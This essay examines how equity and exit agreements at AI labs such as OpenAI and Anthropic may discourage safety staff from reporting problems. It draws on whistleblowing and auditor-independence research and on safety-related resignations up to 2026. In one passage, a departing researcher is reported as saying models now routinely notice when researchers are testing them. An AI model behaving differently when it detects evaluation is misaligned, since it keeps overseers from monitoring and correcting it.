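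CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024) reports that in OpenAI's three tender rounds since 2021, former employees typically sold months after current ones. In at least two rounds, former employees could sell only up to $2 million each, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. People who had joined competitors weren't in the official tender and had to sell in separate transactions with OpenAI or investors it had approved.

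With one sale a year, an employee with $10 million of vested units could have sold them all at once before resigning, but would have needed five years to sell them after leaving. That gave even people with nothing left to vest a reason to stay until the next sale.

OpenAI told CNBC that it had offered all eligible current and former employees the same price, wherever they worked and whatever they had signed. But the same price doesn't help much if one person can sell five times as much as another. In an internal document, OpenAI said it separated the groups because including former employees would delay sales for current staff, and because everyone in the same tender had to receive confidential information that the company didn't want competitors to see. Those are plausible reasons for separate sales, but they don't explain why former employees needed a lower limit.

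Some insiders worried about another clause, which let OpenAI buy back a leaver's units at any time for their "fair market value". Employees had told the American tax authorities that their units had a fair market value of $0 when OpenAI granted them, and some asked whether the company could now buy them back for nothing. Those tax filings concerned the value on the day of the grant, so a court might well have rejected the idea that they set a later buyback price. OpenAI said it had never required anyone to sell at $0.

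Lawyers disagreed about how unusual this was. Doug Brayley of the law firm Ropes & Gray said OpenAI seemed to be "playing hardball", but that private companies generally have a lot of discretion over buying back their equity. Another lawyer, speaking anonymously, called the treatment of people who joined competitors "undue pressure".

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on AI governance. He resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. He refused to sign the exit agreement and expected that refusing would lose him his vested equity.

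TIME puts that equity at about $2 million. Kokotajlo wrote at the time that it was hard to value but probably made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. If both figures are right, the family had at most about $350,000 in other assets. He told people who were worried about him that the family was fine, and that he wasn't sure whether the sacrifice had been worth it.

His refusal left him only partly free to speak, because the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still applied. He could say that he had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders, but he couldn't publish any internal information behind that view.

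Kokotajlo had not signed the exit agreement, so he could talk about it, unlike those who had. The secrecy depended on everyone signing, and it lasted only about a month after he left. OpenAI then promised not to cancel anyone's vested units, and the encyclopedia entry *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)* reports that he confirmed in May 2024 that he still had his.

He therefore seems to have lost none of the $2 million, but he could not have known that when he refused. Someone with $20 million in other savings could have taken the same risk far more comfortably. Most employees of a fast-growing private company have much of their wealth in its equity, and this kind of threat is hardest for them to resist.

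### OpenAI's retreat

Sam Altman apologised on 18 May 2024, the day after Piper's first article. He wrote that the company had never taken back vested equity and never would, even if people refused to sign. He called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" while running OpenAI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reported that he and other executives took questions from staff at a meeting the following Wednesday.

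The next day, OpenAI told former employees in a memo seen by CNBC that it would not cancel vested units, whether or not people had signed, and would not enforce the non-disparagement terms. It also dropped a ban on soliciting, which usually means recruiting former colleagues or pursuing the company's customers.

OpenAI changed its rules on share sales in June, about two weeks after CNBC described the old ones. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) gives the new terms.

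| What OpenAI's terms or practice had allowed | What it promised in May and June 2024 |
|---|---|
| Cancel the vested units of leavers who didn't sign | Never to take away vested equity |
| Ban former employees from criticising the company for life | To release them, unless the ban was mutual |
| Buy back a leaver's units at "fair market value" | Not to enforce the clause, and to rewrite the documents |
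| Set lower sale limits for former employees | The same limit for everyone |
| Keep people at competitors out of official tender offers | To treat them like other former employees |

These were substantial concessions. Fortune pointed out that the new rules could even allow Dario Amodei and two other Anthropic founders to take part in the late 2024 sale if they still held OpenAI shares.

If holders wanted to sell more than investors had agreed to buy, OpenAI would still let current staff sell before former employees. It also didn't say whether former employees could take part in its donation rounds, in which current staff had given vested equity to charity and received tax benefits.

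The exception for mutual agreements, in which the company also promises not to criticise the employee, could be important because the people most likely to have negotiated one are senior staff who could afford lawyers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) accordingly says that OpenAI was releasing a majority of past employees, not all.

OpenAI later described the release more broadly. It told senators in a letter on 31 July that it had voided the provisions for all current and former employees, according to a letter two members of Congress sent Altman the following week (Warren and Trahan, 2024). It isn't clear whether that included the mutual agreements.

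Outsiders had trouble checking even the original release, because anyone still under the agreement couldn't say so. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an essay from soon after the release, noted how few former employees had publicly confirmed it. The title refers to warrant canaries, statements on some companies' websites that they have never received a secret government order for customer data. A company removes the statement if it receives such an order, so readers can infer what happened. A former employee could likewise post a dated statement that they were under no secret agreement, and take it down if that changed.

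### Who knew?

Altman said he had not known about the provision but should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that it had existed since 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. He said the delay was his fault.

Vox's documents make it hard to accept without further explanation that Altman didn't know about the equity clauses. Kwon had signed a separation letter containing the 60-day condition. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement, and papers with his signature still contained such terms on 29 April 2024. Altman had signed the holding company's founding documents in April 2023, including the clauses on vested equity and tender offers. Vox asked how the clauses had got there without his knowledge, and OpenAI didn't answer directly.

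Gizmodo wrote that the documents suggested Altman did know about the clauses. The documents are somewhat weaker evidence than that, because chief executives sign long legal documents they haven't read closely. The exchanges with leavers are stronger evidence that the company as a whole hadn't just overlooked the clauses. When leavers asked for more time, its representatives reminded them of the threat to cancel their units. When one man hired a lawyer, someone replaced that threat with a threat to block the sale of his units. It is still unclear who authorised that change.

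Some employees didn't find the apology reassuring. One who resigned in early June wrote in a company-wide Slack channel that leadership's responses had completely broken his trust. He asked how people could trust Altman to develop powerful AI safely if the company had threatened its own departing staff.

### Demands for a right to warn

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight. Their first request was for labs to stop making or enforcing agreements that ban criticism over risks, and to stop withholding vested pay to punish such criticism. They also asked for an anonymous way to report concerns and a culture in which staff could criticise the company openly.

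OpenAI had already dropped its ban on criticism for most leavers, but the letter's signatories also wanted companies not to punish employees who publicly revealed confidential information about risks after other ways of reporting them had failed. A company could drop every non-disparagement clause and still prevent such disclosures through its confidentiality agreements. This request was harder to accept than ending bans on criticism, because labs have good reasons to keep some information secret, such as details that would help someone steal a model.

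OpenAI whistleblowers took a legal route in July, with a complaint to the markets regulator, the SEC. SEC rules forbid companies to stop people from reporting possible violations of securities law, including through confidentiality agreements. Warren and Trahan list four allegations from the complaint:

- OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
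- They had to keep the agreements themselves secret.
- They had to give up the rewards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

The last allegation also concerns money, because the SEC can pay people whose information leads to a large penalty. An employee who has waived that payment still takes the financial risk of reporting but can't receive the reward.

The whistleblowers argued that the SEC should act even if OpenAI was already changing its contracts, because other companies might otherwise conclude that they could use similar terms until somebody exposed them. The SEC does not normally confirm whether it is investigating a complaint, so it is hard for outsiders to learn what came of this one.

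OpenAI told the senators that its employee handbook now allowed staff to report concerns to any government agency, and that it had opened an anonymous hotline in March 2024. Warren and Trahan asked which document would prevail if the handbook contradicted an employee's contract. A departing employee would need to know the answer before relying on the handbook, particularly if the contract put millions of dollars at risk.

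### Anthropic's severance agreements

That summer, an outside critic, citing private information, claimed that Anthropic had also used secret non-disparagement agreements. He said the company had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to criticise it or tell anyone about the promise. He knew of no case in which Anthropic had withheld vested equity.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied in July 2024 that the company had routinely included non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said Anthropic had since decided that the practice conflicted with its mission, and had begun removing the terms from its standard agreements on 1 June. He also said that people who had signed the terms were free to disclose that, and that the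 company would not enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns.

Severance is extra money a company offers someone who is leaving, often because it has dismissed them. Suppose the hypothetical researcher loses their job and the lab offers $200,000 in return for a promise not to criticise it. If the researcher refuses, they give up the $200,000 but keep the $4.5 million of vested shares. That is much weaker pressure than OpenAI's, and the researcher at least receives something new for the promise.

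The public is not much better off, though. If the agreement is secret, people can't tell whether the lab paid for a former employee's praise or silence. So besides the promise not to enforce the agreements, McCandlish's statement that people could disclose them also mattered.

### Exit terms in 2025 and 2026

Labs don't usually publish their exit agreements, so the public knows much less about the terms they have used since 2024. The absence of another scandal is weak evidence that secret agreements have disappeared, because OpenAI used them for about five years before the public found out.

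The threat to block sales is harder to use at a company whose shares are publicly traded. Once Google or Meta has delivered vested shares, employees who leave can ordinarily sell them on the stock market without the company's help. The same will be true at Anthropic once its lock-up ends. A public company can still offer severance in return for silence.

Andrew Ho's case gives some indication of what people who leave OpenAI, which is still private, can now say. Ho resigned as a researcher in July 2026 after eight months, and wrote on X the next morning that the frontier labs were overvalued. He advised eligible colleagues to sell in tender offers because the price might fall by half after a listing. Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, reports that Ho had about $700,000 of vested equity that he couldn't sell until OpenAI had listed and its lock-up had ended.

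If that equity had vested evenly from a four-year grant, Ho also gave up about $3.5 million of unvested shares by resigning. He publicly criticised the company's valuation even though he had good financial reasons to stay quiet. He described his vested equity as a huge proportion of his net worth. He was also starting a business that would sell training data to the same labs.

This suggests that Ho didn't feel bound by a ban on criticism, but he didn't describe his exit terms. His complaint was also about the share price, and a company might react differently to a former safety researcher who accused it of hiding a dangerous result. Ho said he was still worried that his shares would lose value, but he didn't say he feared OpenAI would take them away.

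## Does owning equity make employees less likely to report problems?

OpenAI's exit terms put pressure on departing employees by threatening their equity, but equity can discourage criticism even when nobody makes a threat. Bad news about a company tends to lower its share price, so an employee who reports a problem may lose money on their shares. This matters most for safety staff, because their job is to find problems.

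Independence here means being able to reach an unwelcome finding, state it and act on it without a large personal loss. Acting on it might mean refusing to approve a launch, going to a regulator or resigning. Someone can be independent in some of these respects but not others. For example, a researcher might judge the evidence fairly and tell managers about it, but be unable to afford to resign if they ignore it.

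Equity can discourage employees from reporting problems in two ways. They may fear losing unvested pay, because a company can dismiss people who cause trouble. They also have a stake in the share price, which gives them a reason to avoid bad news even if their job is safe. The fear ends when the equity vests or the employee leaves, but the stake in the share price lasts until they sell.

### What an unwelcome report costs

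A safety researcher with $10 million of shares in a lab might find something worrying while testing a new model. If the researcher believes that reporting it will delay the launch and cut the share price by 5%, they would expect to lose $500,000 by reporting it, even if managers were grateful.

If the report also has a one-in-ten chance of getting the researcher dismissed, the expected loss grows by $380,000, a tenth of the unvested shares' value at their new price. This somewhat overstates the harm, because a dismissed researcher can earn money elsewhere instead of working for those shares.

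The table compares this researcher with people who have the same information but different pay.

| Who makes the report | Loss if the share price falls 5% | Unvested pay lost if dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Employee with $6m of vested and $4m of unvested shares | $500,000 | $3.8m |
| Employee with $4m of deferred cash and no shares | none | $4m |
| Employee with a cash salary only | none | none |
| Former employee who still holds $6m of shares | $300,000 | none |
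| Former employee who has sold everything | none | none |

Employees paid only in cash, including deferred cash, have no stake in the share price but still risk losing their jobs. A researcher who resigns and keeps their vested shares no longer faces dismissal but still has a stake in the share price.

These losses would occur only if the report delayed the launch. If the researcher thinks there is a one-in-four chance that managers will act on it, the expected loss from the fall in price is $125,000. But a researcher who expects managers to ignore the report also has less reason to write it.

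Options can make the loss larger. If an option has an exercise price of $50 and the share price falls 5%, from $100 to $95, the option's value falls 10%, from $50 to $45. Someone with $10 million of these options would lose $1 million. If the exercise price is very low, the option's percentage loss is almost the same as the share's.

### Stock options at companies that misreported

The most direct evidence on equity and silence comes from companies accused of misleading investors about their finances. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examined whether such companies gave ordinary employees more stock options, and whether more options were associated with less whistleblowing. Misreporting usually makes a company look more successful than it is, so employees with options gain for as long as it continues.

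Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few* (2016) describes a sample of 784 shareholder lawsuits, filed between 1996 and 2011, that accused 663 companies of misreporting over a combined 1,243 years. The researchers compared these companies with all the others in ExecuComp, a database of executive pay, that had not been accused.

Companies granted 14% more options during the periods of alleged misreporting, according to Fortune (2017). CFO magazine reports that ordinary employees' options averaged 2.49% of all shares at the misreporting companies, from the start of the violation until its discovery, and 1.62% at the comparison companies. Misreporting companies also granted more options than they had in other years. Those that granted the most during the misreporting were more likely to avoid a whistleblowing allegation.

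Call and colleagues conclude that companies use options to discourage employees from speaking up. Rajgopal went further in the press release, saying that even a small increase in stock-based pay can make an employee less likely to report wrongdoing they have seen. The study's data can't support Rajgopal's claim, because they count allegations against companies and don't record which employees knew about the misreporting or how many options each of them had.

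In *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Richard Sloan called the evidence "largely circumstantial" and said that further research needed to rule out other explanations. Companies that misreport could plausibly grant more options without intending to buy silence. A company that has inflated its share price may find options an unusually cheap way to pay people. A company that is short of cash would have a reason both to misreport and to pay in options.

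Company culture could also explain the pattern. According to Athens CEO, the researchers found that companies with an arrogant culture were more likely both to misreport and to pay in stock. Employees at such companies might keep quiet because they fear their bosses, regardless of what their options are worth.

*Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management* (Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western, 2019), a later study that measured something different, found that companies did more to manage their reported profits when ordinary employees received more options. The companies did this through business decisions, such as when to spend money, rather than through accounting adjustments. The study also tested two of the explanations above, a shortage of cash and an overvalued share price, and neither explained the result.

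The link was weaker at companies under closer monitoring. The researchers' summary, *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019), says that monitors seem to pay more attention to financial reporting when employees receive large equity grants. If so, outside scrutiny can offset some of the effect of equity. But listed companies have to publish their accounts, so outsiders can check them much more easily than an AI lab's unreleased test results.

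Call and colleagues' sample could also understate the effect because it contains only companies that shareholders sued. If options had kept everyone at another company quiet and the misreporting had never come out, that company would have counted as honest.

### Who exposes fraud, and what happens to them

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) found in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* that shareholders rarely expose fraud in their companies, even though their own money is at risk. The researchers read about 800 news articles for each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to work out who first brought it to light. Of the 152 cases that the company's own management or board did not expose, employees exposed 17%, more than any other group, and shareholders exposed 3%.

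Employees come across evidence of problems at work, while most shareholders would have to look for it. At an AI lab, for example, safety staff see test results that outside investors never see.

Dyck and colleagues tested whether a financial stake made people more likely to expose fraud by grouping shareholders with the analysts and auditors who act for them. They found no significant effect, and adding employees at companies with large option holdings didn't change the result. This gives no support to the idea that equity makes employees more likely to expose fraud, but the test is weak because it mixes employees with outsiders. It also counted option holdings as large if they averaged more than $6,699 per employee. Anthropic's average after its listing, counting both options and RSUs, was more than 6,000 times that amount.

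Employees seemed more likely to report fraud when they could earn money by doing so. Under the US False Claims Act, people who reveal fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers. Such cases are more common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds there and 14% in other industries. The three whistleblowers in the sample whose cases had settled received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

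The lives at stake in healthcare don't seem to explain why its employees were more likely to expose fraud, because employees in other sensitive, regulated industries were no more likely than average to do so. Healthcare companies' flatter hierarchies didn't explain the difference either. The rewards also don't seem to have led to many false accusations, as the proportion of frivolous lawsuits was lower in healthcare than elsewhere.

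Most whistleblowers received no such reward. Of those whose names became public, 82% said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their responsibilities. Dyck and colleagues write that an employee who wants to protect their reputation does best to change jobs quickly and say nothing.

Share prices fell by an average of about 20% in the two days around the exposure of a fraud. The safety researcher with $10 million of shares would lose $2 million in a fall of that size, four times the loss from the delayed launch.

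Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, also found that retaliation was common. They took a random sample from public lists of well-known whistleblowers, with cases from 1978 to 2020. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and reporting harmed the careers of 43% to 57%. The figures are ranges because some cases lacked information.

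Their study also gives some indication of why people hesitate to report problems. At least 13 of the 30 whistleblowers feared retaliation, and at least 12 doubted that anyone would act on their report. Only two seem to have worried about how it would affect the organisation. This might suggest that the fear of losing unvested pay deters people more than their stake in the share price does.

However, 43% of the cases took place in government, where there is no share price. The sample also includes only people who eventually reported, so it would miss anyone who stayed silent to protect their shares. At least 87% of those who reported had a moral motive, which may be why they overcame their doubts.

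Beri and Baker nevertheless expect reporting to be unusually costly at AI companies, because whistleblowers may have to give up very lucrative careers.

### Why auditors can't own their clients' shares

In the United States, listed companies must pay an outside auditor to check their accounts. Under SEC (2021), an auditor isn't independent if the audit firm, anyone it assigns to the audit or a member of that person's immediate family has any direct investment in the client, however small, including shares, bonds and options. Someone who inherits shares in a client generally has 30 days to sell them after learning of the inheritance and gaining the right to sell.

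Under the rules, an auditor isn't independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would conclude that the auditor couldn't be impartial, even without evidence that the investment has influenced the audit. An audit is only useful if investors can trust it, and the SEC's *Final Rule*, which adopted an earlier version of the rules, stressed the need for an auditor "whose only master is the investing public".

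Concern about auditors' financial ties to clients goes back at least to the 1920s. Psychologists have since given another reason for banning such ties: people often can't tell when a conflict of interest has affected them. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that most professionals who give biased advice aren't consciously corrupt. Small pressures build up over time until people sincerely believe conclusions that suit them, a process the researchers call moral seduction.

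Experiments in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) support this account. Participants' judgements shifted towards the side they were affiliated with, even when they had a clear incentive to be objective. Their private judgements were consistent with their public ones, which suggests that they believed their biased assessments. The bias came from affiliation rather than share ownership, but an employee with equity has both.

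Equity could therefore affect what safety staff conclude as well as whether they report it. The researcher in the example has to decide whether an odd test result shows a dangerous ability or a badly designed test. If $500,000 makes the second explanation slightly more appealing, the researcher may decide there is nothing to report. They wouldn't feel silenced, so a promise not to punish whistleblowers wouldn't help.

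The accounting researcher Mark Nelson did not accept the argument about auditors. He wanted more data before any reform and thought the profession deserved more trust. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006) that doing nothing was riskier than reform. They had conceded in their original article that eliminating every conflict of interest would be far too expensive.

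The ban on owning shares also leaves a large conflict in place, because auditors can still lose a great deal by reporting bad news about a client. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* points out that companies hire, pay and can dismiss their own auditors. Dyck and colleagues found that half of the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% when someone else exposed the fraud.

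### Where the comparison with auditors fails

Safety staff would not meet the auditors' standard even if they sold all their shares, because the rules also bar auditors from being employees of the client. Auditors also shouldn't check their own work, but safety staff often help build the safeguards they test. A company's internal auditors are a closer comparison, because they are employees too.

The ban also costs auditors far less than a similar ban would cost safety staff at a frontier lab. Auditors are paid by their audit firm, and they can still buy shares in all but a few companies. Safety staff would lose most of their pay unless the lab replaced their equity with cash.

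Investors rely on the auditor's opinion, which the law requires companies to obtain. Safety staff, by contrast, mainly advise their own managers, who can ask others for advice and may already allow for bias. But if a lab publishes its staff's tests as evidence that a model is safe, the public is in much the same position as investors reading audited accounts.

Accounting has detailed standards, so another accountant can often tell whether an auditor's judgement was reasonable. Safety staff's judgements can be harder to check. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) notes that key commitments in AI companies' safety policies can be subjective or open to interpretation. Vague standards make it easier for a financial interest to influence a judgement without anyone noticing, including the person making it.

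### When colleagues own shares too

A report that lowers the share price costs colleagues money as well. At Anthropic's listing price, a 5% fall would cost employees an average of about $2.2 million each, including unvested equity. Losses would vary widely, but a safety researcher would know that an alarming report could cost many of their immediate colleagues more than a year's salary.

Homewood and colleagues discuss how outside reviewers could check whether an AI company follows its own safety policy. Reviewers would need to interview staff, who might withhold or alter information, partly to keep their high pay. Staff might also do this because groups may behave dishonestly when their members share a reward, as an earlier study cited in the paper found. Homewood and colleagues say this would be particularly important if employees see a model launch or a rise in the company's value as a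 shared reward.

Owning equity may make employees less likely to report problems, but the work that suggests this doesn't test it at any AI company. It also lists other reasons for silence, including fear of retaliation, worries about confidentiality agreements and a belief that speaking up won't change anything. Outside reviewers could help in some cases, because employees sometimes tell them about problems they haven't raised with senior managers.

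No published study seems to have measured whether equity changes what safety staff at AI labs report. Researchers could study this by comparing employees who joined at different times, since Anthropic's earlier grants have gained far more value than its recent ones. If equity discourages reporting, earlier hires should raise fewer serious concerns than newer colleagues doing the same work. The comparison would need to account for other differences, since earlier hires may also be more experienced or more committed to safety. Researchers would also need a lab's internal records, which labs have little incentive to share.

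### Could ownership encourage reporting?

Shareholders also lose money if a lab causes a disaster, so an employee with shares has a financial reason to prevent one. Whether this outweighs the cost of a delayed launch depends on how likely the disaster is. Suppose a researcher has $10 million in shares, and reporting a problem would delay a launch and reduce their value by 5%, or $500,000. Suppose also that a disaster would halve the share price and the report would certainly prevent it. If the researcher thinks the chance of disaster is 20%, staying silent has an expected cost of 10% of the shares' value, or $1 million, so the shares give the researcher a reason to report.

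At a 1% chance of disaster, silence has an expected cost of $50,000, less than the cost of reporting, so the employee is financially better off keeping quiet. The two costs are equal at a 10% chance. Even if the disaster would make the shares worthless, it would have to be at least 5% likely before reporting paid off financially.

A 1% chance of a disaster that killed many people would be worth reporting, but an employee's possible loss on their shares doesn't reflect how bad the disaster would be. Most of the harm would fall on people outside the company, and shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. Equity therefore encourages employees to report dangers that are fairly likely and would badly damage the company. It gives them much less reason to report unlikely catastrophes, which are a large part of what safety staff look for.

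Owners may also take a longer view than people on a salary. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* sets out the argument that executives with stock should be more willing to report fraud, because a company's long-term value depends on stopping it early. The paper also cites evidence against this, including a 2018 study by Rose, Brink and Norman, which found that people were less likely to blow the whistle when they held stock they were free to sell. If the same is true at AI labs, vesting alone wouldn't remove the pressure to stay quiet.

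The long view also depends on employees expecting to hold their shares for a long time. An employee who can't sell for three years will probably still own the shares when a hidden problem comes out, but one with a large sale scheduled for next month would be better off if the problem stayed hidden until after the sale.

Equity can also make dissent easier, since a researcher who has sold enough shares can afford to resign and has less to lose if the share price falls. Owning $6 million in shares that the researcher can't yet sell has the opposite effect, because bad news could reduce their value and they provide no money to live on.

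Some evidence suggests that people in secure positions are more willing to speak up. Dyck and colleagues found that half of the financial analysts who exposed frauds already had a top industry ranking, compared with about 10% of other analysts covering the same companies. They suggest that successful analysts worry less about retaliation, though the sample was small and people may simply be more likely to believe a famous analyst. The typical whistleblower in the cases Beri and Baker studied was also well educated and doing well at a large organisation. Senior safety researchers at AI labs often have similar advantages, and many could find another job within weeks. But unlike an outside analyst, they may have most of their wealth in the company they would be criticising.

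## What do departures and protests over safety show?

There is no direct research on whether equity keeps safety staff quiet, so people often argue from individual cases. Some researchers have resigned from labs they considered reckless, and at least one gave up all his equity in the lab to do so. Others have criticised their employer while still working for it. These cases prove that retention pay and equity don't stop everyone from leaving or speaking out, but they are little evidence of how many people the money does affect.

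### Who left, and why

The table lists well-known departures between April 2024 and October 2026 that the press has linked to safety or ethics, wrongly in two cases. Cells are blank where the reports give no details.

| Who left, and when | Role | Length of service | Equity | Stated reason | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, April 2024 | AI governance | about 2 years | kept about $2m that he had expected to lose | lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly | AI forecasting |
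| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | co-led a safety team | about 3 years | | safety had come second to products | Anthropic |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | safety researcher | | | a world in peril from several connected crises | |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI, February 2026 | researcher | | | OpenAI's approach to advertising | |
| Noam Shazeer, Google DeepMind, June 2026 | co-led Gemini | | | none about safety | OpenAI |
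| John Jumper, Google DeepMind, June 2026 | led AlphaFold | nearly 9 years | | none about safety | Anthropic |
| Alex Turner, Google DeepMind, by July 2026 | safety researcher | | | Google's deal with the Pentagon | no job when he wrote about leaving |
| Josh Engels, Google DeepMind, August 2026 | safety researcher | | | danger from self-improving AI | METR, a non-profit |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | pretraining researcher | 4 months | lost all his Anthropic equity, kept his OpenAI equity | both labs were racing recklessly | said he was leaving the industry |
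| Bilal Chughtai, Google DeepMind, September 2026 | safety researcher | | | AI was advancing faster than work to make it safe | helping people work on catastrophic risks |
| Sofia Liguori, Google DeepMind, October 2026 | engineer working on electricity grids | about 3 years | | Google's military work | |

The two departures mistakenly attributed to safety are Shazeer's and Jumper's. In *Scoop*, an Axios report on Coxon's resignation, Mills (2026) writes that researchers, particularly from Google, had already resigned over safety. She links to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), which describes both men as defecting to rival labs and gives no safety reason for either departure. In his announcement, quoted in The Indian Express' *After top AI exits, Google parent Alphabet stock tumbles*, Jumper called Google DeepMind "a special place" and thanked his colleagues.

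The other reasons vary a lot, and only some of these people left because they feared their employer would build something it couldn't control. Sharma's resignation letter, quoted by Gizmodo, mentions dangers well beyond AI. Hitzig feared that OpenAI would weaken its own principles to keep people using its products. Liguori objected to present-day military uses of AI, and *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* (HR NEWS) reports that she thinks talk of rogue AI distracts from those uses.

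Of the nine people who gave safety or ethical reasons, only Leike is known to have gone to another frontier lab. DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026) reports that Engels turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI before joining METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. He presumably gave up a lot of pay, since the two labs are among the industry's best-paying employers and a non-profit has no shares to offer.

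This pattern partly reflects who explains their departure in public. A researcher who leaves one lab for another can hardly call the whole industry reckless, so someone who moved partly over safety might give a blander reason and never appear in a table like this one.

Only two of the eleven equity cells are filled in, those for Kokotajlo and Coxon, who talked about their finances. People who gave up money have a good reason to mention it, because it makes their warning more convincing, while those who waited for a large grant to vest before resigning have much less reason.

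### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon was 27 when he announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on 8 September 2026. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, the last four months at Anthropic. His job was to make models more capable rather than to work on safety. He worked on pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns from vast amounts of text.

The former Anthropic researcher wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, and that both were racing to build AI that improves itself and could become too powerful to control. Fortune (2026) reported that he thought OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the risks but were locked in a race. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that he called the safety work at both companies inadequate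 to the pressure they were under, but didn't call it fake, and that he said private companies shouldn't be making such decisions alone.

Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what it would do later, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip steps in overseeing its models. He also said models now routinely notice when researchers are testing them, which makes them harder to monitor. Mint reports that Coxon wanted AI companies to coordinate and thought a temporary pause in making models more capable might be necessary.

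Coxon reported no wrongdoing at Anthropic, although the headline on Mills' article calls him a whistleblower. He predicted where competition would lead, and other people can assess that prediction without access to the company's secrets.

Coxon said he left Anthropic with no equity because employees have to stay six months before any vests. He told Mills he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". The size of his grant isn't public, but a hypothetical recruit with $4 million of shares vesting over four years would forfeit all of it by resigning after four months. Most of that would have been pay for future work. Staying two more months would have secured an eighth of the grant, or $500,000, of which about $333,000 was for the four months already worked.

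Anthropic's listing was also close. Its shares began trading on November 19, and Coxon would have completed six months early that month. Reports had appeared in August that the company was preparing to list, so he probably knew that waiting about ten weeks could have left him with shares in a listed company.

Coxon still had his OpenAI equity, though, which complicates the claim that he had nothing to gain, because bad publicity for Anthropic might help OpenAI, its closest rival. But he criticised OpenAI at least as harshly and called for the whole industry to slow down, which would probably reduce the value of his equity. Owning it may also have made it easier for him to resign without another job. There is no public information about how much it was worth or whether he had sold any of it.

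### The colleagues who agreed with him

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. In the posts Stanciuc quotes, he gave Anthropic credit for its efforts but said it still had no plan for aligning superintelligent AI. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that several other employees endorsed Coxon's concerns.

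Hubinger wrote this about ten weeks before the listing, while still working there. An employee with a stake in the share price had a reason to keep such thoughts private, so his posts are evidence that equity doesn't always silence people.

Hubinger's warnings are weaker evidence that he could have said anything he liked. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned about similar dangers for years, and The Free Press Journal's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* reports that he published an essay that same month urging the industry to slow down. An Anthropic employee who says AI could be catastrophic is repeating what the company's leaders also say. Revealing that a particular model had failed a safety test just before its launch would be a much harder test of an employee's freedom to speak, and Hubinger did nothing like that.

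Coxon and Hubinger agreed about the danger but not about whether to keep working at Anthropic. Another Anthropic safety researcher wrote, in a post archived by The Code, that they stayed because they hoped their work would make extinction less likely. That may be right, but staying also lets a researcher keep their job and unvested shares, and people often can't tell how far their own interests have influenced a judgement. Outsiders can't tell either, because someone with no equity might have stayed for the same reason.

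### A letter the labs endorsed

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development, so that governments and companies could slow down later. It doesn't ask any company to slow down now.

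The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, relays a rough count of who had signed by the evening of the launch.

| Company | Signatures | Staff listed on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The percentages are approximate because LinkedIn can overstate the size of a workforce. It listed more people at Anthropic in July than the company reported having at the end of September, even though Anthropic was growing rapidly.

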